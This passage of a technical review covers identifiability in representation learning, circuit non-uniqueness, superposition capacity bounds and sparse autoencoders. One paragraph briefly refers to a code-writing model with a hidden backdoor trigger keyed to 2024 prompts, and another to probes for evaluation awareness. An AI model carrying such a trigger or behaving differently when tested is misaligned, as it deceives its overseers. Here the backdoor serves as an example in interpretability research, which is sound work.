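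Every new coordinate therefore depends on every old one. The proof reduces all cases to the rotated Gaussian:

1. Replace each coordinate with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Apply a rotation that mixes all the coordinates.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

With two uniform factors and a 45° rotation, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0.24, 0.76). Raising only the first original factor to 0.84 changes both new coordinates, giving (0.50, 0.92). A method trained only on images cannot determine which set of coordinates generated them, so any representation it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

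The theorem considers the worst case over generative models. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Their theorem implies that disentanglement can succeed only if the method has an inductive bias and the data match that bias.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether six existing methods had suitable biases. All were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder gives each image a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample drawn from the Gaussian with those means and variances. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as this Gaussian departs from a standard Gaussian. The six methods strengthened or modified this penalty, or added another to make the coordinates independent.

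They trained each method on seven datasets with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, compares the two coordinates that have the most information about a factor. It is high when only one of them is informative.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. A later version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

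Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to choose good models without labels. Reconstruction error and the other training quantities were not consistently related to disentanglement. They then tested whether settings chosen with labels would transfer. The chosen settings matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time with a new seed on the same dataset and measure, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure changed. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a later classifier needed.

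The theorem does not predict most of these results, because the VAEs already had inductive biases that might have been enough for disentanglement. But it does explain part of the selection problem. Two models that differ by one of the theorem's remappings fit the images equally well, so we cannot tell from the fit which one is disentangled.

### Adding information about the factors

One remedy is to give the learner additional information along with the images. Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that use an observed auxiliary variable, such as time or a class label, that changes how the factors are distributed. Suppose a recording has two equally long parts. In the first, z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ has variance 1, and in the second the variances are reversed. The rotated coordinates then have covariance 1.5 in the first part and −1.5 in the second, so a learner given the boundary between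 the parts can reject them. If it pools the parts, the covariances cancel. Theorems for nonlinear generators use the same idea but require richer changes in the factors' distribution.

Identifiable methods based on time structure date from 2016, before the 2018 theorem. Locatello and colleagues recommended this approach, and also recommended weak supervision, such as telling the learner which images share a factor, and settings where the learner can interact with its environment.

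Causal representation learning typically requires data from several interventions on the factors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for language models, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

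### Structure that breaks the symmetry

Other researchers kept the data unlabelled and looked for assumptions that rule out the remappings. Some VAEs turned out to contain such an assumption by accident. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) points out that rotating the latent coordinates does not change the ideal VAE objective. But in practice the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, which breaks this symmetry. Designers probably chose independent noise because it was convenient to compute.

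The training penalty makes precision costly, which in effect limits how small the noise can be overall. Take two coordinates whose noise levels must satisfy σ₁σ₂ = 1, and a linear decoder that turns (z₁, z₂) into (4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂, 5z₁ − z₂). The noise adds an expected squared error of

50σ₁² + 3σ₂²,

where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. The best allocation puts less noise on z₁ and gives an error of 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5. If the encoder rotates its coordinates by 45° and the decoder compensates, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. The error is smallest when the columns are orthogonal, so a VAE prefers coordinates that change the image in orthogonal directions.

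Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting the noise be correlated across coordinates, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that move and rotate, disentanglement fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The drop shows that the bias is real, but even 0.33 is low. The bias also can't separate two factors whose effects are orthogonal and equally strong, because every rotation then gives the same loss. Locatello and colleagues used independent noise throughout, so their results show how unreliable this bias is.

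In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proved that two stronger assumptions are sufficient. The factors must be non-Gaussian, and the generator must be a local isometry, meaning that a small change in the factors changes the image by an equal amount. The isometry condition is JᵀJ = I, where J is the matrix of the generator's derivatives. It has to hold for some rescaling of each factor, possibly after a linear mixing. Isometry rules out nonlinear remappings like the one in the theorem's proof, because they stretch some regions and compress others. Rotations remain possible, but they change the distribution of non-Gaussian factors, so linear ICA can undo them.

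Their algorithm fits a flat approximation around each image, joins these approximations into one map and then applies linear ICA. They tested it on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images from an image generator, each with two known factors. On images of cats that varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for one baseline autoencoder. The algorithm succeeded on all eight sets and ran in seconds. The autoencoders took over an hour and did no better than a simple linear method.

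These conditions were favourable because only two factors varied, independently and uniformly, and the images densely covered their possible combinations. Covering ten factors as densely would take 3,000⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, images. However, *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) shows that a generator that is only close to a local isometry is still identifiable up to a linear map and small errors.

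*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) also allows dependent factors. It requires that each factor change the image in a direction orthogonal to the others, that all combinations of factor values be possible, and that some further technical conditions hold. The paper illustrates the second requirement with a ball on a rectangular field. The ball's position can be described by x and y coordinates or by distance and angle from a fixed point. Both pairs change the position in orthogonal directions, but some combinations of distance and angle would put the ball off the field, so the second requirement selects x and y. On a curved stretch of running track, the same requirement would favour distance and angle. The factors selected therefore depend on the range of the data as well as on the concepts.

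Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but it is consistent with the theorem, which concerns learning without such assumptions. The theorem refuted the claim that fitting the data with independent coordinates is enough to recover its factors. Beyond that, it redirected research towards stating and testing assumptions. Anyone who gave up on unlabelled data because of the theorem would have missed cases like those of Horan and colleagues. The experiment was stronger evidence than the theorem against the methods then in use, because it tested the biases those methods had.

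### Many explanations of one small network

A similar problem affects explanations of a network's internal computation. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one circuit and one interpretation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit.

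Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that carry out its steps. For example, a network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". To test a match, they copied the activations of the chosen units from one input into a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms they tried, 159 in total.

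As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in that experiment had exactly one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits may differ by only one connection. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are stronger evidence of it. Méloux and colleagues could see every weight and intervene on every unit, which a disentanglement method cannot do. Even so, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. The ambiguity came from tests that were too permissive, so stricter tests might reduce it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account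 for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

They also ask whether uniqueness matters. If an explanation only has to predict behaviour on the tested inputs, any of the perfect circuits is enough. The choice matters when a developer uses the explanation to predict behaviour on other inputs or the effect of an edit. For the earlier code-writing model with a hidden trigger, two circuits could agree on every 2023 prompt and differ on 2024 prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even equivalent examples of the same concept can yield substantially different circuits.

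### Matching claims to causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that interpretability researchers state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which alternative answers their evidence cannot tell apart. They separate three kinds of causal question, here applied to a model that refuses harmful requests. The associational question is whether activations predict refusal, which researchers can answer with a probe. The interventional question is whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The counterfactual question is whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not automatically support a stronger claim.

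How much must be identifiable depends on the task:

| Task | What the evidence must determine | Ambiguity that does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classification | The representation up to an invertible linear map and a shift | Rotating all the coordinates |
| Steering a model towards a concept | The group of coordinates that belongs to the concept | Mixing coordinates within the group |
| Editing one piece of knowledge | Each individual coordinate | Changing the order or scale of coordinates |

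Rotating the Gaussian therefore does not harm a linear probe, whose weights can be rotated to compensate, but it matters to someone who edits one coordinate and expects only one factor to change. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations has the same problem, because its decoder can undo any invertible remixing of the coordinates. The sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder rules out many of these remixings, but not necessarily all.

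In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used language that readers could take to claim more than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how they interpret common verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, but many researchers may use it only to mean that a probe can read the property.

Neel Nanda and colleagues are more pragmatic and judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. The evaluation-awareness probes that had learned to recognize benchmark formats support this reply. Researchers can use an identifiability argument to work out which properties, such as format, to vary independently of the label,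 but only for alternative explanations they have thought of.

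## How many features a layer can hold

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more features than a layer has dimensions, so they need some idea of how many a layer can hold. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer of 4,096 activations could hold only 4,096 features. Language models appear to have far more. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more.

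According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. Reading one feature then picks up some of the others, an error known as interference, but this does little harm if few features are active at once. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy models, small networks that compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, depending on how sparse and important the features were, the networks gave some their own dimension, dropped others, and packed others together in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons.

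Shi and colleagues also work through the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both. The decoder uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and returns ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are active, so its expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ alone and ignoring f₂ gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, storing both features reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. But the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however small p is.

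### Storing directions

The overlap of two directions is the inner product of their unit vectors. Welch proved in 1974 that among m unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) ],

which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. For 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016.

Random directions come surprisingly close to this limit. Set each coordinate of each vector to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The overlap of two vectors is then an average of d independent values of ±1, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply, as they did to the description-length bound. The chance that any pair overlaps by more than ε is less than m² exp(−dε²/2), which is at most 1 when

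d ≥ 4 ln m / ε².

The number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, which follows from a form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. With ε = 0.1, a million directions fit in about 5,500 dimensions and a billion fit in about 8,300.

### Reading features back

Storage is only useful if something can read the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two requirements. Suppose that a layer stores feature values z₁, …, z_m as x = Σ zⱼaⱼ, where aⱼ is the direction of feature j, and that at most k of the values are non-zero. A linear probe bᵢ for feature i returns

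bᵢ·x = Σ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ).

If each probe equals its feature's direction and no overlap exceeds ε/k, the total interference is at most ε for feature values between −1 and 1. By the formula above, 4k² ln m / ε² dimensions are enough. For a million features, 20 of them active, and an error of at most 0.5, this bound is about 88,000 dimensions.

Garg and colleagues prove that the near-quadratic dependence on k is unavoidable. The Welch bound can't show this, because a probe doesn't have to match its feature's direction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap heavily, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both features perfectly. Only the products bᵢ·aⱼ between one feature's probe and another feature's direction have to be small. The products for all pairs form an m × m matrix of rank at most d with entries near 1 on its diagonal. By an existing theorem, such a matrix must have some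 large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every large subset of the features to show that interfering pairs are common. It then follows from a counting theorem about graphs that some probe picks up many other features. At least half of those features push the probe's reading in the same direction, so activating k of them makes the error too large.

A decoder that searches for a sparse z needs far fewer dimensions. Among the lists z′ that reproduce x exactly, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers every k-sparse z from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. But the search requires solving an optimization problem, while a network layer applies one linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues show that for binary features, adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each linear probe doesn't significantly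 increase capacity.

Their bound covers every combination of k features, including the one that interferes most with a given probe. On typical inputs, interference from different features partly cancels, and its size is of order √(k/d). With 5,500 dimensions and 20 active features, this is 0.06, although overlaps of 0.1 could in principle add up to 2. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate how wide a randomly coded layer must be for threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features on random inputs. When m is far larger than k, the required width is 16, 8, 4 or 2 times k log m, depending on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or only the probability of any error, and on whether each unit's threshold is fixed or optimized. For a million features with 20 active, these formulas give between 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions,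 while the guarantee for every input required 88,000 for the easier task of reading single features.

### Computing new features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Adler and Shavit study networks that take a list of binary features, at most two of them active, and compute the ANDs of m chosen pairs. Inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. The same architecture must be able to compute the ANDs for any ordered list of m pairs, and its weights determine which list it handles.

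The lower bound comes from counting. There are at least m! ordered lists, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million outputs, that is about 18.5 million bits. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the network needs on the order of m log m parameters. If it also has a constant number of d × d layers, d must be at least on the order of √(m log m). A more careful argument extends this to networks that make some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct an error-free network with on the order of √m log m neurons. Their extension to k active features makes the network larger by a factor of about k2^k log m, and 2^k alone exceeds a million when k is 20.

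The table compares the rates for m = 1,000,000, with constants left out and natural logarithms.

| What the layer must do | Order of the width | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Store nearly orthogonal directions | log m | 14 |
| Allow recovery by sparse optimization, k = 20 | k log(m/k) | 216 |
| Allow reading by one linear map, k = 20 | between (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m | 1,400 to 5,500 |
| Compute m chosen ANDs, k = 2 | between √(m log m) and √m log m | 3,700 to 13,800 |
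| Give every feature its own neuron | m | 1,000,000 |

These values are not usable widths. The constant in the first row is 4/ε², which turns 14 into 5,500 at a tolerance of 0.1.

Published bounds can differ widely and still be correct, because they cover different tasks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair of n features with about √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,414 features, which form about a million pairs, this rate gives 38 neurons, roughly a hundredth of Adler and Shavit's lower bound. Their bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any list, and an arbitrary list takes many bits to specify, whereas "all pairs" is one fixed function with a short description. A network that has memorized a million unrelated facts is probably closer to Adler and Shavit's case. The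 ignored factors can also be large. When each input feature has its own neuron, the width of Hänni's layer is of order log⁸ n, and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features.

### When simple geometry matched the data

A language model's loss is an average over ordinary text, so it should depend more on typical interference than on the worst overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this idea to predict how loss falls with width. In its toy model, when only feature j is active, output i receives an unwanted contribution proportional to the overlap of directions i and j. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which averages 1/d for random directions in a layer of width d. Doubling the width should therefore halve the part of the loss that comes from interference.

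Their simulations followed this 1/d rule for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as the network represented all the features. The loss fell faster than 1/d when the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell faster than about 1/i^1.5. When the network dropped rare features, the loss depended on how often those features occurred.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to a constant plus C/d^α. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width d removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%. For the Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. These results match the prediction well, even though it was made without knowing which directions any model had learned.

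The prediction doesn't need those details because the best arrangement and a typical one are almost equally good. The Welch argument also shows that the average squared interference under a linear readout is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), or about 1/d. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó measured random codes of various shapes and found them within 0.05% of that lower bound. Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between directions in the models' final matrices, which turn activations into predictions, shrinks roughly as 1/d. But random directions would do the same, so the measurement doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement.

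The match is also weak evidence of how many features a model has. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final matrix, which leaves out the abstract features of the middle layers. Wider models are usually deeper as well, and they have no theory of how depth affects the loss. Another toy model predicts the same 1/width law by averaging independent noise across parameters, though it applies mainly to overparameterized networks. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that most work on superposition assumes uncorrelated features. Correlated features can help reconstruct one another, so overlap isn't always harmful. A stronger test of the theory would hold the width fixed, change the feature statistics, and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

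### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The constructions above show what weights could do, and in 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to show that training finds such weights. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An active input is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would therefore have an average error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

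In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network embedded its inputs in random directions and added them back to its output, which amounts to training the neurons on ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes different inputs. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero, and a network trained with mixing lost it as soon as they trained it further on targets without mixing. Increasing the mixing from zero lowered the loss, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully work out the network's mechanism, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs.

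A reader commenting on an earlier forum version by Jai, Sara and colleagues suggested that training might find computation in superposition if the loss penalized large errors more heavily, because such computation does many things imprecisely. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed this in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the mixing and trained the same kind of network on the fourth power of the error. The network still computed only half of the 100 functions when trained on squared error, but with the fourth power it computed all of them about equally well. Its loss was then about one twenty-sixth of that of the best baseline without superposition.

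They could also explain how the trained network worked. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. A simplified network with the same sets of neurons and only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The outputs are somewhat too small, which limits interference.

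A calculation by Linda and Phil, in a forum post from July 2026, shows why the exponent in the loss matters. It uses three features, exactly one of which equals 1, and two neurons with a linear readout. Giving two features a neuron each and ignoring the third produces an error of 1 a third of the time, so the average squared error is 1/3. Superposing the features, with their directions 120° apart and the readout scaled by 2/3, makes every output wrong by 1/3, so the three squared errors also add up to 1/3. Training on squared error therefore doesn't favor superposition. With fourth powers, the average loss is still 1/3 for the first solution but only 1/27 for the second.

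The tie depends on the linear readout. Elhage's toy models also used squared error but applied a ReLU to the output. With the three directions 120° apart, the unwanted outputs are negative, so the ReLU removes them and recovery is exact. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much a nonlinear output can help in a similar model. If the output is cubed and each feature is active with a small enough probability p, superposition can reduce the squared error by order pd³. Without superposition, or with a linear output, the reduction is only of order pd.

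So a small trained network can compute in superposition, but having the capacity doesn't guarantee that it will. The network trained on squared error had room for the shared code but never learned it. Language models have many layers and train on a different loss, cross-entropy, so neither result applies directly to them. Training may also find different circuits from the ones theorists design. On the all-pairs AND task, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in a trained toy model, whereas the constructions of Hänni and of Adler and Shavit are sparse. Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND linearly readable. Reading an AND from a trained network with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training created that feature or that the network uses it.

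### Choosing a dictionary size

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose how many directions its dictionary will contain. The storage bound sets no practical limit on that number. In 4,096 dimensions, the random construction guarantees room for about 28,000 directions if overlaps can be as large as 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if they can be as large as 0.2. The theorem doesn't determine how much overlap a particular network can tolerate.

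Adler and Shavit's bound looks more like a ceiling, because it limits d neurons to computing on the order of d²/log d features. For 4,096 neurons, that is about two million, ignoring the constant factor. But the bound applies only to features that a few layers compute themselves, and only for arbitrary tasks. The activations may also carry features from many earlier layers, so a dictionary of twelve million directions wouldn't contradict the theorem.

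The bounds are more useful for estimating how many features can be active at once. A standard sparse autoencoder reads each feature with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU, so the near-quadratic rate of Garg and colleagues applies. If we again leave out constants, 4,096 dimensions allow about √(d/log m) active features, which is 17 for a million directions and 14 for a billion. Making the dictionary a thousand times larger therefore lowers this number only slightly, while doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. On typical inputs, more features can be active than this worst-case rate allows.

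Features in real dictionaries are harder to read than those in random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, with 4.5 to 85 times as many directions as dimensions. Even with the best linear readout, all 40 had more interference than random codes of the same shape, by up to 20%. In the worst case, some feature also became unreadable with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random codes. The excess interference varied with the depth of the layer but not with the size of the dictionary. It almost disappeared when they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized copy of the same model, so it reflects what the model had learned. A larger dictionary is therefore unlikely to reduce it, and may split one of the network's features into several.

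## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the features

A layer may have room for a million features, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to find them without knowing their directions or when they are active. Theorists split this task into two problems. In sparse coding, we know the directions and have to work out which of them make up a given activation vector. In dictionary learning, we have to learn the directions too.

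### Sparse coding and its hard cases

Let the columns of D be m feature directions in d dimensions. Given an activation vector x, sparse coding looks for the code z that minimizes

‖x − Dz‖, where z has at most k non-zero entries.

Trying every set of k directions is infeasible, because with m = 4,096 and k = 40 there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst combinations of dictionary and input. In practice, researchers minimize the sum of the absolute values in z, as in the previous section, or use a greedy search such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the direction that best fits the unexplained remainder of the input.

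Even a perfect search is of little use if several codes fit equally well. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules this out. A dictionary has the property for s features if, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero entries. When δ is small, any s of the directions are close to orthogonal. Suppose that two codes, each with k active features, produce the same x. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the property holds for s = 2k, the left-hand inequality forces the difference itself to be zero, so only one code fits. Candès, Romberg and Tao proved in 2005 that if δ is small enough, minimizing the sum of absolute values finds this code, with an error proportional to any noise in x.

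Random directions have the property with high probability if d is large enough. But an SAE learns its directions, so someone would have to check them. With 4,096 directions and 40 active features, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 to check, and no known shortcut works for every dictionary. Showing that the property fails can be much easier. Zhu and colleagues found that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. Equal amounts of the two almost cancel, so the left-hand inequality fails unless δ is close to 1. This matters only if both are sometimes active on the same input.

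### One pass instead of a search

An SAE's encoder computes each input's code in one pass rather than searching for it separately. The code is z = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. Statisticians call this amortization, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by skipping the search.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap is never zero when there are more features than dimensions. No such encoder can return the exact value of every feature for every sparse code, even if D satisfies the RIP and a search would succeed. The proof for non-negative features and b = 0 goes as follows.

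1. The encoder receives x = Dz, so before the nonlinearity it computes Pz, where P = WD is an m × m matrix. All the information passes through the d numbers in x, so the rank of P is at most d.
2. Activate feature i alone. The encoder must return its value, so Pᵢᵢ = 1.
3. Now activate feature j as well. The output for feature i becomes zᵢ + Pᵢⱼzⱼ. It must still equal zᵢ, so Pᵢⱼ = 0.
4. Repeat this for every pair. P must be the identity matrix, which has rank m. Since m is greater than d, this is impossible.

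The ReLU cannot help, because it passes positive numbers on unchanged.

The proof requires exact values for all sparse codes, and it applies even when the layer is only one dimension short. It therefore shows that some error is unavoidable, but not how large the error is. O'Neill and colleagues describe their result as global and worst-case. They point out that it is consistent with earlier theorems in which a one-layer encoder finds the active features with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary. The argument also does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

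Their experiments on synthetic data give a rough idea of the gap's size. The data had 16 features, three of them active, in 8 dimensions. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a large hidden layer had a correlation with those codes about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder's. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%, but the extra hidden layer barely improved the codes.

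O'Neill and colleagues found a different pattern on GPT-2. They had one language model describe 500 features from each method and another use the descriptions to predict when the features would activate. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding. If the amortization gap were the main obstacle, sparse coding should have done best, because it solves for each code separately. They attribute sparse coding's lower score to poor optimization and have no explanation for the hidden layer's advantage. A more powerful encoder may also find properties that the network itself cannot extract with a linear map, a problem it shares with flexible probes.

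### Stable directions, unstable codes

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tests a weaker requirement, that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds should learn the same directions and assign the same codes, apart from differences in order and sign. If they don't, at least one of them has failed to find the true features, but both could still be wrong even if they agree.

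They prove that perfect agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. A small version of their example has four directions in a plane, proportional to (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two vectors and also two-thirds of the sum of the last two. Every other point in the plane can also be written using either pair. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct everything equally well without ever using the same features. The full construction places the whole dictionary in a k-dimensional subspace, so it shows what can go wrong in principle but gives little evidence of how often it does.

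To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues require the isometry only for combinations of features that occur in the data. They take two random inputs and let S be the set of features active on either one. The RIP inequality then has to hold for codes that use the features in S. To estimate how well it holds, they use

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the directions in S. This is also the sum of a direction's squared overlaps with the rest of S, averaged over the directions. It is zero when they are all orthogonal. Computing it for every pair of inputs would be too expensive, so for each input they use the 2k features with the largest values before the encoder discards any.

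Their main theorem says that two SAEs nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if this data-specific condition holds, if both SAEs reconstruct nearly every input accurately, and if the combinations of active features are varied enough (for example, no two features always occur together). The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The guarantee covers only the data distribution used in training. After a conference had accepted the paper, they began translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that one of the assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

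They began with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest values and discards the rest, and made three changes in turn. They allowed negative values, added a training penalty based on R, and replaced the encoder with one that repeats its step five times so it can correct for interference. The synthetic data and the activations both had 768 dimensions, each dictionary had 4,096 directions, and k was 40. For each pair of runs, they matched the features and divided the number active in both runs by the number active in either.

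| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the theory-led encoder made the codes almost perfectly reproducible. Part of the improvement has a simpler cause. The synthetic features took both positive and negative values, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two directions to represent such a feature, but its dictionary had room for only one per feature.

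On the language model Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and also the lowest overlap, 0.375. Two of its runs shared about 22 of their 40 active features, compared with 23 for the ordinary SAE and 31 for an SAE changed only to allow negative values. On the vision model DINOv2, the multistep encoder again had the lowest overlap, and the isometry penalty gave the highest. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimization, which their theorem does not cover.

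The isometry penalty helped when orthogonal matching pursuit replaced Pythia's trained encoder, raising the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. Better-conditioned dictionaries therefore made the search more consistent, as intended, but they did not help the trained encoder.

The Pythia SAEs don't meet the theorem's conditions, so these results don't contradict it. Their inputs have length 1, so errors of 0.15 to 0.18 are far from negligible. R is also too coarse a measure to show that the isometry holds. With 80 directions in S, an eigenvalue of zero would make the codes non-unique but add only about 0.0125 to R. The penalty reduced R on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, while random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.10.

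### High scores without the right features

Synthetic data allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the learned directions with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and average sparsity.

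When the features had very different frequencies, as they seem to in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. They found almost only the most common features, which makes sense because missing a feature active on a few inputs in a million adds very little to the average reconstruction error.

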